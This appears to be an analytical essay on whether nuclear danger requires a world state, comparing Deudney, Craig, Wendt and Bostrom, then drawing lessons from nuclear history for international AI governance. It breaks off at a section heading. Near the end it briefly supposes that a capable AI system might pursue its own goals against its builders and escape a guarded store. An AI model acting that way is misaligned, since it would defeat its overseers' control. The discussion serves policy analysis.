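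The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had also failed to agree that spring. Their review conference, held roughly every five years, ended in New York on 22 May without a final document, for the third time in a row. The main dispute was over a line saying that Iran could "never" have nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear plants. Negotiators had already cut a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START.

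Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences keep deadlocking over a single regional issue and should not focus on one. The treaty is still in force, and the lack of an agreed document doesn't change any country's obligations. The attacks on Iran seem more serious than the failure to agree. A country that accepts inspectors reveals where its nuclear plants are, and other governments will now wonder whether doing so makes them safer.

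### New order or old?

The case that states have built a new order gradually is stronger than it may look after such a year. States have largely completed the first task that Truman, Attlee and King set in November 1945, which was to share the science. More than 180 countries have promised to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes and to let foreign inspectors check that they do, which would have astonished the consultants of 1946. In doing so, they have given up an important part of their sovereignty.

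The countries that worried Russell most still live under the old order, though it is better managed. No nuclear power has handed its weapons to anybody or let an outside body decide whether it may keep them, and each can veto enforcement against itself or rely on a friendly state to do so. In The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), Abigail Hall of the Independent Institute, an American think tank, describes the end of New START as a shift from a "rules-based" to a "power-based nuclear order". But the earlier order was less rules-based than this suggests, since the rules between the great powers lasted as long as both sides found them useful, and the rules for everybody else have depended a good deal on American protection and pressure.

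Every treaty in the table above has lapsed or lost a member, and each time the government responsible had the right to withdraw or let the treaty expire. Gradualists can fairly say that eighty years is a short time in which to change how states live together, but these losses weaken their case because a gradual process should keep what it has gained.

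## Does safety from nuclear war require a world state?

Governments could abandon those treaties because no authority above them could make them stay. A small group of scholars thinks this is the underlying problem, and that international anarchy and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist forever. They agree with Russell about the problem but disagree with one another about the solution. Some want a world state with a monopoly on major weapons. Others think governments could bind one another tightly enough that no monopoly would be needed.

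### Two realists who changed their minds

Realists expect states to compete for power and put their own safety first, so they usually have little interest in world government. John Herz, a German-born American realist, is best known for describing the "security dilemma", in which one state arms to feel safe, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and everyone ends up worse off. In his 1957 article *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, he argued that people had come to rely on territorial states because fortresses and armies gave each one a "hard shell" against invaders, but bombers and missiles can fly over these defences.

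*Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) explains that Herz first wanted a holding operation, in which the superpowers would limit their aims and learn to live side by side. He hoped people would then slowly come to see mankind as one group. He did not design a world government, and he thought detailed plans for world institutions had little to do with the realities of his time.

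Herz (1968) took back some of his argument in *The Territorial State Revisited*. Nation-states were proving more durable than he had expected, and dozens of former colonies had just worked hard to become nation-states themselves. People evidently want a state of their own for many reasons besides protection, so a state that cannot protect them from missiles may still keep their loyalty.

Hans Morgenthau's views changed more. In 1947 he had called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster", but Craig shows that ten years later he told a Senate subcommittee that complete disarmament would amount to setting up a world government, because nothing weaker could enforce it. He soon concluded that a world state was necessary but out of reach, because countries arm to compete for power and must settle that competition before they can disarm. The only other routes were surrender by one superpower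 or conquest by the other, and he rejected both.

Morgenthau expected the contest to end when one system proved better at meeting people's basic needs. Something close to this happened between 1989 and 1991, when the Soviet system collapsed. Gorbachev had already called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and a much stronger United Nations, yet neither Washington nor Moscow gave up all its nuclear weapons. This is consistent with Morgenthau's view that a settlement was only a precondition, and it suggests that ending a rivalry is not nearly enough.

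### Repair, reform or revolution

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sorts answers to the nuclear danger by how much they would change:

- *Repair*: nuclear weapons are one more military invention, and each state should respond with better strategy, forces and defences.
- *Reform*: states should rely on deterrence and use diplomacy and arms control to make it steadier. Anarchy stays. Waltz and Jervis belong here.
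- *Revolution*: anarchy itself has to end, because states can no longer provide security.

Deudney is a revolutionary in this sense. He argues that states have grown over the centuries to keep up with the reach and force of weapons. By the Second World War, a country the size of France or Germany was too small to be secure, and only continental powers like the United States and the Soviet Union were large enough. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles then made even those two too small, and the only larger size left is the whole world. Realists often compare states to billiard balls, which collide and roll on, but Deudney thinks states are now too fragile to survive such a collision.

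In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) added that the usual practices of states have themselves become dangerous. Putting weapons under one command and keeping them ready for quick use protected people when armies were slow and could do only limited damage. Now that a missile can cross the world in under an hour, the same practices leave a few people only minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

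Deudney also relies on a discovery made after Russell's and Einstein's time. In the 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the interiors of the continents for several years, ruining harvests. A large enough attack could therefore starve the attacker's own people even if nobody fired back. Deudney counts this "nuclear winter" as a reason for revolution, and it would make a war worse. But it also gives every leader another reason not to start one, so defenders of deterrence can cite it too.

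### Restraints instead of a state

Deudney thinks the bomb has blocked both of the usual ways of forming larger states. Conquest no longer works against a country that can destroy its conqueror, and, as Fagley had told the federalists, the world has no outside enemy to unite against. Deudney avoids this problem by denying that a world government has to be a world state.

People tend to assume that anarchy can end only in hierarchy, with somebody at the top giving orders. Deudney describes a third arrangement, which he calls negarchy, in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules. His model is the United States before the Civil War, when the federal government was weak and the states kept their own militias. A nuclear union on these lines would have several parts:

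- Governments would declare all their fissile material, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. The world's stock of bomb material would roughly fill a school gymnasium.
- They would dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon but keep the means of rebuilding some, at remote and heavily protected sites. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's.
- They would open their weapons laboratories, as Bohr had wanted, and publish the results of their tests.
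- Several authorities, not one leader, would have to agree before anyone used a nuclear weapon.
- Leaders who broke the rules would face criminal trial as individuals.

Deudney would also like governments to consider banning ballistic missiles, because they arrive within the hour and cannot be recalled, whereas bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back. He also suggests that the members might occasionally explode a nuclear bomb in a remote place, with their leaders sitting as close as is safe, so that nobody forgets what such weapons do.

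Most of these measures would "lengthen the fuse" by adding time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to use them. An American president can now order an attack in minutes. Under Deudney's scheme, a leader would first have to rebuild the weapons, probably over weeks or months, while other countries watched and began to rebuild theirs. A country that cheated would gain little, so the union would not need an army to punish it.

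The writer Jonathan Schell proposed this last idea in 1984. It is still a kind of deterrence, because countries would hold back for fear that others could retaliate later instead of at once. Deudney's revolution is therefore closer to reform than its name suggests, and he accepts that shallow and deep arms control differ in degree. This makes the revolution easier to begin, but it also makes it harder to say when anarchy would end.

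### Craig's reply

Campbell Craig, an international relations scholar at Cardiff University, agrees with Deudney that anarchy has to go, but thinks that only a "Weberian" world state could end it. The name comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Craig argues roughly as follows:

1. No great power will give up its nuclear weapons unless it is certain that its rivals have done so.
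2. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few could decide a conflict.
3. Only a body that can search everywhere and overpower any cheat could provide that certainty.
4. A body with those powers is a state, whatever its founders call it.

His main evidence is the failure of international control in 1946. The American and Soviet governments would not take the risk when only one of them had the bomb, and he sees no reason to think that governments with thousands of warheads would take it now.

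The evidence from 1946 supports Craig's first step well, but it does not show that either government would have accepted a world state. Moscow denounced that idea too, and Truman never adopted it. Craig says that neither superpower would submit to a state it could not control, which counts against his own proposal at least as much as against Deudney's.

Craig also objects that Deudney's union would amount to an American peace. In 2012 Deudney and John Ikenberry, a Princeton scholar, called for American leadership towards the worldwide triumph of liberal government. Craig doubts that anybody except the United States could set up a liberal union, and he is sure that Russia and China would refuse to join one that it dominated. The union would then have to keep nuclear weapons and a chain of command to defend itself against them, and the world would be much as it is today. The union could wait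 for Russia and China to become liberal and then join, but that would be a slow response to an urgent danger. Or the United States could try to build forces so superior that they had to give way, but that might cause the war that everyone wants to avoid.

This is a strong objection to the 2012 proposal but a weaker one to Deudney's later scheme, under which China could dismantle its warheads and admit monitors without holding free elections. American dominance also looks less likely than it did when Craig called the United States a "liberal hyperpower", since the country has left several arms treaties and Deudney now regards it as a major obstacle to reform. But without American leadership, it is hard to see who would persuade the nine nuclear governments to join.

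Craig's better question for Deudney is whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials ran the inspections. It plainly would not. Deudney can answer that nobody would run the union, because every member would inspect every other. That might work while members agreed on what the inspectors had found, but when they disagreed, somebody would have to decide, and the old dispute over the veto would resume.

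### Wendt's five stages

Alexander Wendt, another American theorist, thinks that a world state will come whether or not anyone sets out to build it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He sees two forces pushing towards it. People and groups struggle to have others recognise them as equals, an idea he takes from the philosopher Hegel, and they remain dissatisfied until they succeed. Meanwhile rivalry under anarchy makes weapons and wars more and more destructive, so it becomes too costly to go on denying others that recognition. He expects five stages:

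1. In a *system of states*, governments do not accept one another's right to exist, and nothing limits war.
2. In a *society of states*, they recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a *world society*, they settle disputes peacefully, but have no common defence against a state that will not.
4. Under *collective security*, they defend one another, but each keeps the right to stop doing so.
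5. In a *world state*, they give up that right.

Wendt thinks each stage before the last is unstable because some people still lack secure recognition or some states can still attack, and that the last stage removes both problems. He does not say how long reaching the last stage will take, because he thinks the speed depends on historical accidents. Wendt (2015) repeated the claim in a lecture at Hiram College.

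The theory helps to explain why empires and slavery lost their legitimacy, and why countries such as France and Germany no longer prepare to fight each other. But if every setback is treated as only a delay, it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against the theory. Russia recognised Ukraine's borders in the 1990s and invaded it in 2022, which looks like a step back from the second stage to the first. Shannon and Wendt (2005) argued over this problem in an exchange that began with *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*. Vaughn Shannon accepted that a world state was possible but held that people can choose to move backwards as well as forwards.

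Even if Wendt is right that a world state will eventually form, a nuclear war could happen first. If a world state takes two hundred years to form and the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one until then is about 13 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it is about 82 per cent. Survival until then depends on how well people manage anarchy, which the reformers discuss much more than Wendt does.

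### Could anyone resist it?

Deudney's main objection to a world state is the old fear that it could become an inescapable tyranny, and he points to how many of their own people governments have killed. Einstein accepted this risk because he feared war more. Craig also takes it seriously, but he thinks it is better to look for ways to prevent tyranny than to settle for a weaker scheme that cannot work.

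He does not say what those ways would be, and they would be hard to find. Rivals would trust a world state to disarm everybody only if no group of them could defeat it, but then no group could defeat it if it turned tyrannical. A constitution could divide control of the weapons among several branches of government, but a deadlocked government might not act against a cheat in time. Protections against abuse would therefore weaken the certainty that the world state was meant to provide.

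Deudney argues that a world state would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the large armies and secret services that make tyranny easy. But inspectors looking for hidden bombs would need to enter buildings in every country, and somebody would have to protect them. Even the union he proposes would need substantial government, including common standards of policing and courts with worldwide jurisdiction.

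The present order also carries this danger. Deudney points out that nuclear weapons have made states more secretive and more like monarchies, because one person can start a war without asking a parliament and kill millions. The citizens of nuclear states already live under a power they cannot check, though they can at least hope to change their government or move to another country.

### What if a member leaves?

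A world state could also break up. In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, Pavković (2015) considers how Schell, Wendt, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the world federation advocate James Yunker deal with a member that wants to leave.

| Theorist | What happens to a member that leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yunker | It may go in peace. Members keep their own armies and nuclear weapons | The danger of nuclear war remains |
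| Etzioni | A global authority may use force, because the right to live outranks sovereignty | Force could start a nuclear war, and he exempts Russia and the United States |
| Schell | Others rebuild their weapons too, so it gains nothing | A country about to lose a war may not care |
| Wendt | It commits a crime, and the world state suppresses it | Suppression could turn into civil war |

Schell's answer matters most here because Deudney adopted it. Pavković imagines a country, such as Israel, that is losing a conventional war and expects to be occupied. It may rebuild its nuclear weapons and use them, even if others will do the same, because it thinks occupation would be worse. Deudney's union would control nuclear weapons but leave states free to fight with other weapons, so it could not remove this motive. Russell had raised the same problem with every ban on nuclear weapons.

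The early American union, Deudney's historical model, strengthens this worry. It ended in 1861, when eleven states tried to leave and the others fought to keep them in. Hundreds of thousands of people died, and the federal government was much stronger afterwards. Deudney avoids part of this problem by letting members withdraw from his union, but governments used the same right to leave Cold War treaties.

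Craig's world state would hold all the weapons itself, so a rebel province would start with none. But the army could split, and each side could take some. So far only one nuclear-armed state has broken up, and the outcome was better than many people feared. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its warheads were in Russia and three other republics. Those three sent theirs to Russia by 1996, and nobody fired one. Moscow had let the republics go, though. When Yugoslavia began to break up the same year, its army fought to hold territory, and it might have used nuclear weapons if it had had them.

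### Getting there

Craig acknowledges that replacing the present order would be dangerous, and part of the danger comes from small arsenals. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of a country's warheads. If the country has 1,500, 75 survive, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If it has agreed to cut to 20, only one survives, and an enemy might gamble on stopping it. A nearly disarmed government also has good reason to panic when it suspects a rival of cheating.

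The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without deployed nuclear weapons, a dozen countries would keep plans for rebuilding them at top speed, and every serious crisis would set off a race to rearm. Protected sites would reduce the advantage of finishing first but would not remove it.

Deudney's argument is still the stronger one on this point. His steps would be taken one at a time, and many of the early ones would help even if no others followed. For example, two governments would both be a little safer if each required more than one person to authorise a launch. A world state, by contrast, would provide most of its benefit only once it was complete, and rivals would have to trust it before they knew whether it worked.

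People have sometimes hoped that a limited nuclear war would shock governments into building a new order. Craig rejects this because he thinks the few survivors of a global war would be in no position to build one. Deudney used to think that a single use of nuclear weapons would bring about major reform. By 2016 he was less confident of this, and feared that a single use would lead to more arms racing and more nuclear use.

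### Why have governments not acted?

Anyone who argues that anarchy is so dangerous needs to explain why governments that know the danger tolerate it. Lewis-Jones (2025) finds in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that neither Craig nor Deudney has done this. He thinks the danger is growing, and cites a recent American war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a full nuclear exchange. War games are a poor guide to how often this would happen in reality, but they show that experienced players can reach that outcome.

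Lewis-Jones argues that states will risk their survival to keep a stable sense of who they are. A government that has described itself for decades as a nuclear power, defending its people against a particular enemy, finds it hard to stop. He recommends "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of against each other. The great powers would keep their rank and recognise one another's equal right to survive, which would make disarmament possible.

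This may be partly right. South Africa dismantled its bombs as white rule was ending and the government wanted a different place in the world. But Lewis-Jones goes too far when he argues that deterrence cannot be about survival because it puts survival at risk. Governments may keep nuclear weapons because they expect to be in more danger without them, just as a patient may choose a dangerous operation because the disease is more dangerous. Ukraine's experience since it gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil has made that view more plausible. Common security also assumes trust, which Craig and Deudney were trying to replace with something else.

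### What each side would have to show

Everyone in this dispute assumes that anarchy with nuclear weapons will end in nuclear war, and they all have to defend that assumption. Craig bases it largely on the definition of anarchy, but a war that anarchy allows may never happen. He and Russell both need a reason to think that the yearly risk of war will stay above some minimum, and the close calls of the Cold War are better evidence for this than any definition.

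Craig would also have to show that great powers that refused a weaker authority would accept a stronger one, which nothing since 1945 suggests, and that its members could restrain it without making it ineffective. Deudney would have to show that governments could detect cheating and match it in time without an enforcer, even when one of them was losing a war. He has some evidence from the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed. But each side kept thousands of other warheads in case the treaty failed, so the treaty did not test whether such an agreement would work without them. Wendt would have to show that his final stage will arrive before a catastrophe does.

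Craig seems right that only something like a state could make rivals certain that nobody has a hidden bomb. But even a world state might fall into civil war, so no arrangement can guarantee safety from nuclear war. If safety means only a very low risk, a world state is one conceivable way to achieve it, and a government can begin on Deudney's early steps without first deciding whether a world state is the only way.

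## What do writers on AI take from the nuclear record?

Craig, Deudney and Wendt were arguing about existing weapons. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a related argument about technologies that nobody has invented yet. His paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", has influenced many people who worry about AI. Other writers have looked to the 1940s for more practical advice, such as how much to keep secret and what to offer a rival.

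### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, as *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* explains. A white ball is a technology that does people a great deal of good. A black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it." His hypothesis is that if people keep inventing things, they will at some point be able to do so much damage that the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

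- Governments cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade, according to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people.

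Russell would have recognised the lack of global governance as the international anarchy he complained about. But Bostrom also fears individuals. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, had discovered how to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that makes about 8,000 people worldwide, and 80 would still succeed if the police stopped 99 per cent of them. Real atomic bombs are much harder to make, but this was good luck, since nobody could have known it before doing the research.

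Another of Bostrom's cases, a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, is closer to Russell's argument. Missile submarines reduced this danger for the nuclear powers, but there might be no equivalent safeguard against a future weapon.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to make such a world safe would require much stronger global governance and preventive policing. To show how far the policing might have to go, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Russell's world authority only had to be stronger than any national army, and could have left most people alone. Bostrom's version of the 1945 argument covers more dangers, but its remedy is more frightening.

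Bostrom's argument shows less than it may seem to, because his hypothesis is that devastation is extremely likely unless people leave the present condition. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted the need for a new order. Bostrom did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, only that nobody should be confident that it is false. People have invented a great many technologies so far without producing what he calls a black ball, a technology that devastates civilization by default. A disaster at his threshold would leave most of humanity alive to remember it, so the lack of one is ordinary evidence that black balls are rare, though it is weaker evidence about inventions unlike any that came before.

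In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The warning seems fair, because a government that could watch everyone would be very hard to remove. People should want good evidence of a black ball before they create such a government.

### Forty-three works

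Most writers who compare AI with nuclear technology have narrower aims than Bostrom. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. She searched two academic databases, a server for unpublished papers and the web for works in English, and found more in their reference lists. She included a work only if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew on a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. She sorts the works into four problem areas:

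- *Early development*: how scientists and governments tried to control atomic energy just before and after the first bomb.
- *International security*: arms races, deterrence and preventing the spread of weapons.
- *International institutions and agreements*: above all the International Atomic Energy Agency and the arms control treaties.
- *Domestic safety regulation*: nuclear regulators, liability for accidents and the reporting of near-misses.

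Hatz finds the works on domestic safety quite optimistic. A modern nuclear regulator expects a plant's operator to show that the risks are below a set level, rather than waiting for an inspector to prove the plant dangerous. Some authors want AI developers to meet the same standard. A government can require this without its rivals' agreement, so the failure of 1946 is barely relevant.

She also notices that earlier works often looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to look at the inspectors and treaties that came later. She suspects that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

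### Lessons from the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe name two conditions under which governments will take radical plans seriously: a technology disruptive enough to widen what politicians will consider, and a sense that international politics has broken down. Both conditions held in early 1946, but much of the support for international control was thin. Some hard-headed American officials backed it because the public liked it, or because they expected to be able to blame Moscow if the talks failed. The public was not very consistent either. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

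Some writers on AI suggest that reformers look for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Stimson called for a deal with Moscow at a cabinet meeting just before he retired, when he had little to lose. But an official who is about to leave can do little to see a proposal through.

It is also hard to tell how much the bomb contributed to this openness to radical plans, because it arrived at the end of a world war. Governments had agreed in 1944 on new institutions to manage the world economy, and delegates signed the United Nations Charter before the first nuclear test, so the war alone was evidently enough to make governments try new things. People who hope that an alarming AI system will have the same effect in peacetime are assuming that much of this openness came from the bomb rather than the war.

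Zaidi and Dafoe have better evidence about secrecy. In January 1946, American planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, when the United States had fewer than ten. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had thought in 1944 that another country could catch up in four years, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet Union could plainly afford a bomb, since its output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. They accept that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, as when President Nixon approached China without first facing hostile voters at home. Still, the American government clearly made worse plans because it hid basic facts from its own staff.

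Secrecy between countries had more mixed effects. In a 2015 study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace found that Szilard's attempts before the war to persuade physicists not to publish their work on fission had limited or ambiguous success. Two well-known episodes show why this is hard to judge. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi kept quiet about measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin.

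Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a firmer conclusion in 2022 from the Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, Ord rejects the idea that researchers can leave most work on AI safety until just before they build a very powerful system. He expects key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety.

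Ord's claim about leaks is well supported. His claim about close rivals is weaker, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, even with excellent spies, and four years would be a very long lead in AI. A rival also needs equipment, money and skilled people, and the history of atomic spying does not show how fast a rival could acquire the chips to use a stolen idea. But Ord's practical advice is sound even if he overestimates the speed of rivals, because it is risky to rely on a lead that may not last.

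According to Hatz, Boudreaux and his co-authors (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think rivals will not consider an AI plan fair either if it locks in one country's lead. By contrast, they think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

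The Non-Proliferation Treaty qualifies this lesson, because it also locks in a lead and nearly every country without the bomb has accepted it. Most of those countries were not competing with the superpowers. So countries that never expected to catch up may still accept a plan that preserves one side's lead, but the one country that does expect to catch up is much less likely to accept it. For AI, that would suggest treating an agreement among the leaders and an agreement with everybody else as separate problems.

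### Does the comparison need close similarity?

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against the common criticism that AI and nuclear technology are too different. She argues that several uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity. People can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and discuss bold proposals more easily because governments once considered equally bold ones. She also counts it as a useful lesson if a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

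One of the works she reviews shows how borrowed concepts can help. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined ideas about nuclear arms races with ideas about companies racing for a patent, and found that spending more on safety can sometimes increase the danger. To use invented numbers, suppose safety work cuts the chance of a disaster from 20 to 10 per cent for each new system. If this makes a developer confident enough to release three systems instead of one, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 27 per cent. The model assumes only that developers trade safety against speed, so it can apply to AI even if AI does not resemble a bomb.

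But Hatz's defence would make almost any comparison useful, because people can copy what worked if AI resembles nuclear weapons and learn from the difference if it doesn't. Her method also cannot settle whether the analogy is useful, since she left out works that made no recommendations, and a critic who thinks the comparison teaches nothing would have few to make. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but not that they are right to use it.

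She could best reply that a good comparison shows people what to look for. Inspectors can track nuclear material because it is physical, scarce and hard to make, which raises the question of whether AI depends on anything similar. The answer may be *compute*, the specialised chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. The nuclear history makes this answer easier to see, though somebody could have reached it without that history.

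Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of cooperation on nuclear safety has the further advantage of comparing several cases, namely American attempts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Governments can share a simple idea fairly freely, but sharing a complicated system requires engineers from both sides to work together, which risks revealing how each side's weapons work. Rivals trying to make each other's AI safer might face the same problem.

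### Where AI differs, and which way it cuts

AI resembles nuclear technology in rather general ways. Both came out of recent science, have peaceful and military uses, and affect the balance of power. Many researchers think AI, like nuclear weapons, could kill people on a global scale. The differences are more specific, and some make control easier.

AI is a *general-purpose technology*, useful in almost every part of the economy. In 1946 hardly anybody earned a living from atomic energy, so states could imagine handing it over. They would give up far more by handing over AI. Dangerous work is also harder to identify in AI, since the same system may help one person repair software and another attack it. But a country that leads in AI has more to offer in a bargain than the Americans had in 1946, when they could offer only the distant prospect of cheap electricity.

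Most AI developers are companies, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a count of several dozen significant AI systems released in 2022, all but three of them from industry. In 2021 the American government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the United Nations is badly suited to dealing with companies, because states built it for themselves. When the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in 2024, it could only encourage the private sector to obey the law. The dominance of companies makes an international agreement harder to negotiate. But a government can license, inspect and fine a company on its own territory, which it cannot do to a foreign army. It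 may be unwilling to do so, especially if it fears that strict rules would help a rival.

The clearest reason AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons is that it can be copied. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. A trained AI system consists largely of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who study the control of computing power, see no direct nuclear parallel to this. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government has a much better chance of controlling a dangerous system before somebody trains it than after somebody copies it.

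People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Chesterman, writing in 2025, saw no evidence of harm as vivid as Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several writers Hatz reviews contrast the disputes over AI with the unified response to the bomb, but that response was less unified than they suggest. Almost everybody agreed that the bomb could destroy a city, but they drew opposite conclusions. Einstein wanted a world government, the American air force wanted more bombs, and Stalin ordered a much larger programme of his own. A disaster caused by AI might therefore convince governments that they need to restrain it, or that they need to have it first.

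The lack of a Hiroshima also has an advantage, since people have been able to argue about AI in public for years before anyone has built *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Zaidi and Dafoe find that serious work on international control of nuclear weapons began late, mainly because so few people knew about the bomb. Bohr wanted an early start in 1944 but could not get one.

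Relations between the great powers have also changed since 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that governments and their publics know more about one another than they did then, and that their economic systems are less opposed. Both changes should make cooperation easier. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had just won a war together, an advantage that the United States and China do not have.

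Once nuclear rivals could retaliate after any attack, more weapons added little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. If they are right, AI rivals could find it harder to settle into the kind of stable balance that Waltz and Jervis described. That would weaken a comforting lesson of the nuclear age, that states can live with a dangerous technology by deterring one another.

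The last difference is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a bomb, might have its own goals and act against the wishes of the people who built it. Russell thought that a state would gain a decisive weapon by cheating on a ban. But a state that secretly builds an AI system it cannot control gains nothing, so every government, including the one in the lead, should want to avoid building one.

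Whether this helps depends on what people believe. Suppose a developer values success at 10 and counts losing control as a loss of 100. If it puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent, the expected value of going ahead is 8.9. At 20 per cent, it is minus 12. Two developers with identical values could therefore make opposite choices, and one optimist among many cautious people could cause the disaster. An international body would not be safe by default either. The authority proposed in 1946 could have kept bombs in a guarded store, but a superintelligence might escape from one.

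### What can one failed negotiation prove?

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt to control atomic energy is close to a single observation. One large shock could have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. Historians also know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

A single case can refute a sweeping claim or prove that something is possible. In 1946 many people understood that an arms race could be catastrophic, and the great powers still did not agree, so a shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. But it is possible for a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world to offer to give it up, because the United States officially proposed to do so, however self-serving its terms.

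It is much harder to learn from the failure of the 1946 talks which plan would have succeeded. If Stalin was as determined to have the bomb as he seems to have been, even someone who believed that rivals usually accept a fair plan might have put the chance of failure at 95 per cent. Someone who believed that rivals never accept one would have been certain of failure. A person who began evenly divided between these two views should now favour the second by only about 51 to 49. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether fairer terms would have worked then, or would work for AI.

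Zaidi and Dafoe propose learning from the many decisions along the way, not just the outcome. This works for secrecy, because anyone can compare what the planners assumed with the number of bombs that existed. It works less well for claims about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, because nobody can check them. Zaidi and Dafoe list some changes that might have led to an agreement, and their sensible guesses include a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position, or two powers of equal strength.

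Some writers also assume what they are trying to prove. Those who call 1946 a missed chance, and conclude that governments must not miss the next one, assume that an agreement was available. Others conclude from the failure to reach one that rivals will never agree to control AI. They assume that today's leaders are in the same position as Truman and Stalin, though companies, chips and the danger of losing control of AI have changed what each side stands to gain.

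The choice of precedent can also decide a writer's conclusion. Chesterman reviews Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024), which compares AI with the space race, fertility treatment and the early internet. For fertility treatment, Britain licensed embryo research and banned experiments on embryos more than fourteen days old. Harding concludes from these examples that democracies can shape a new technology through patient compromise. Chesterman finds them curious choices, partly because fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose and people could more easily agree where to draw the line. But a writer who begins with Hiroshima has also chosen a precedent, one that suggests AI is a weapon that could end civilisation. This makes the case for an international authority look strong before anyone has given a reason to believe that AI is such a weapon.

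People cannot learn from nuclear history whether a future AI system would escape control or let a small group kill millions. They have to study AI systems to find out. In 1945, by contrast, physicists could measure the energy of an atomic explosion, and their critics mostly disputed the politics rather than the physics.

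## What international arrangements are proposed for dangerous AI?

Some people who have studied AI think that superintelligence could kill everyone. Since 2023, they and others have drawn up plans for international control, and the plans have become much more specific. Every plan has to answer the questions that divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946: who holds the technology, what inspectors may examine, who enforces the rules, in what order the parties make concessions, and what happens to the leading party's advantage.

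### An agency like the one in Vienna

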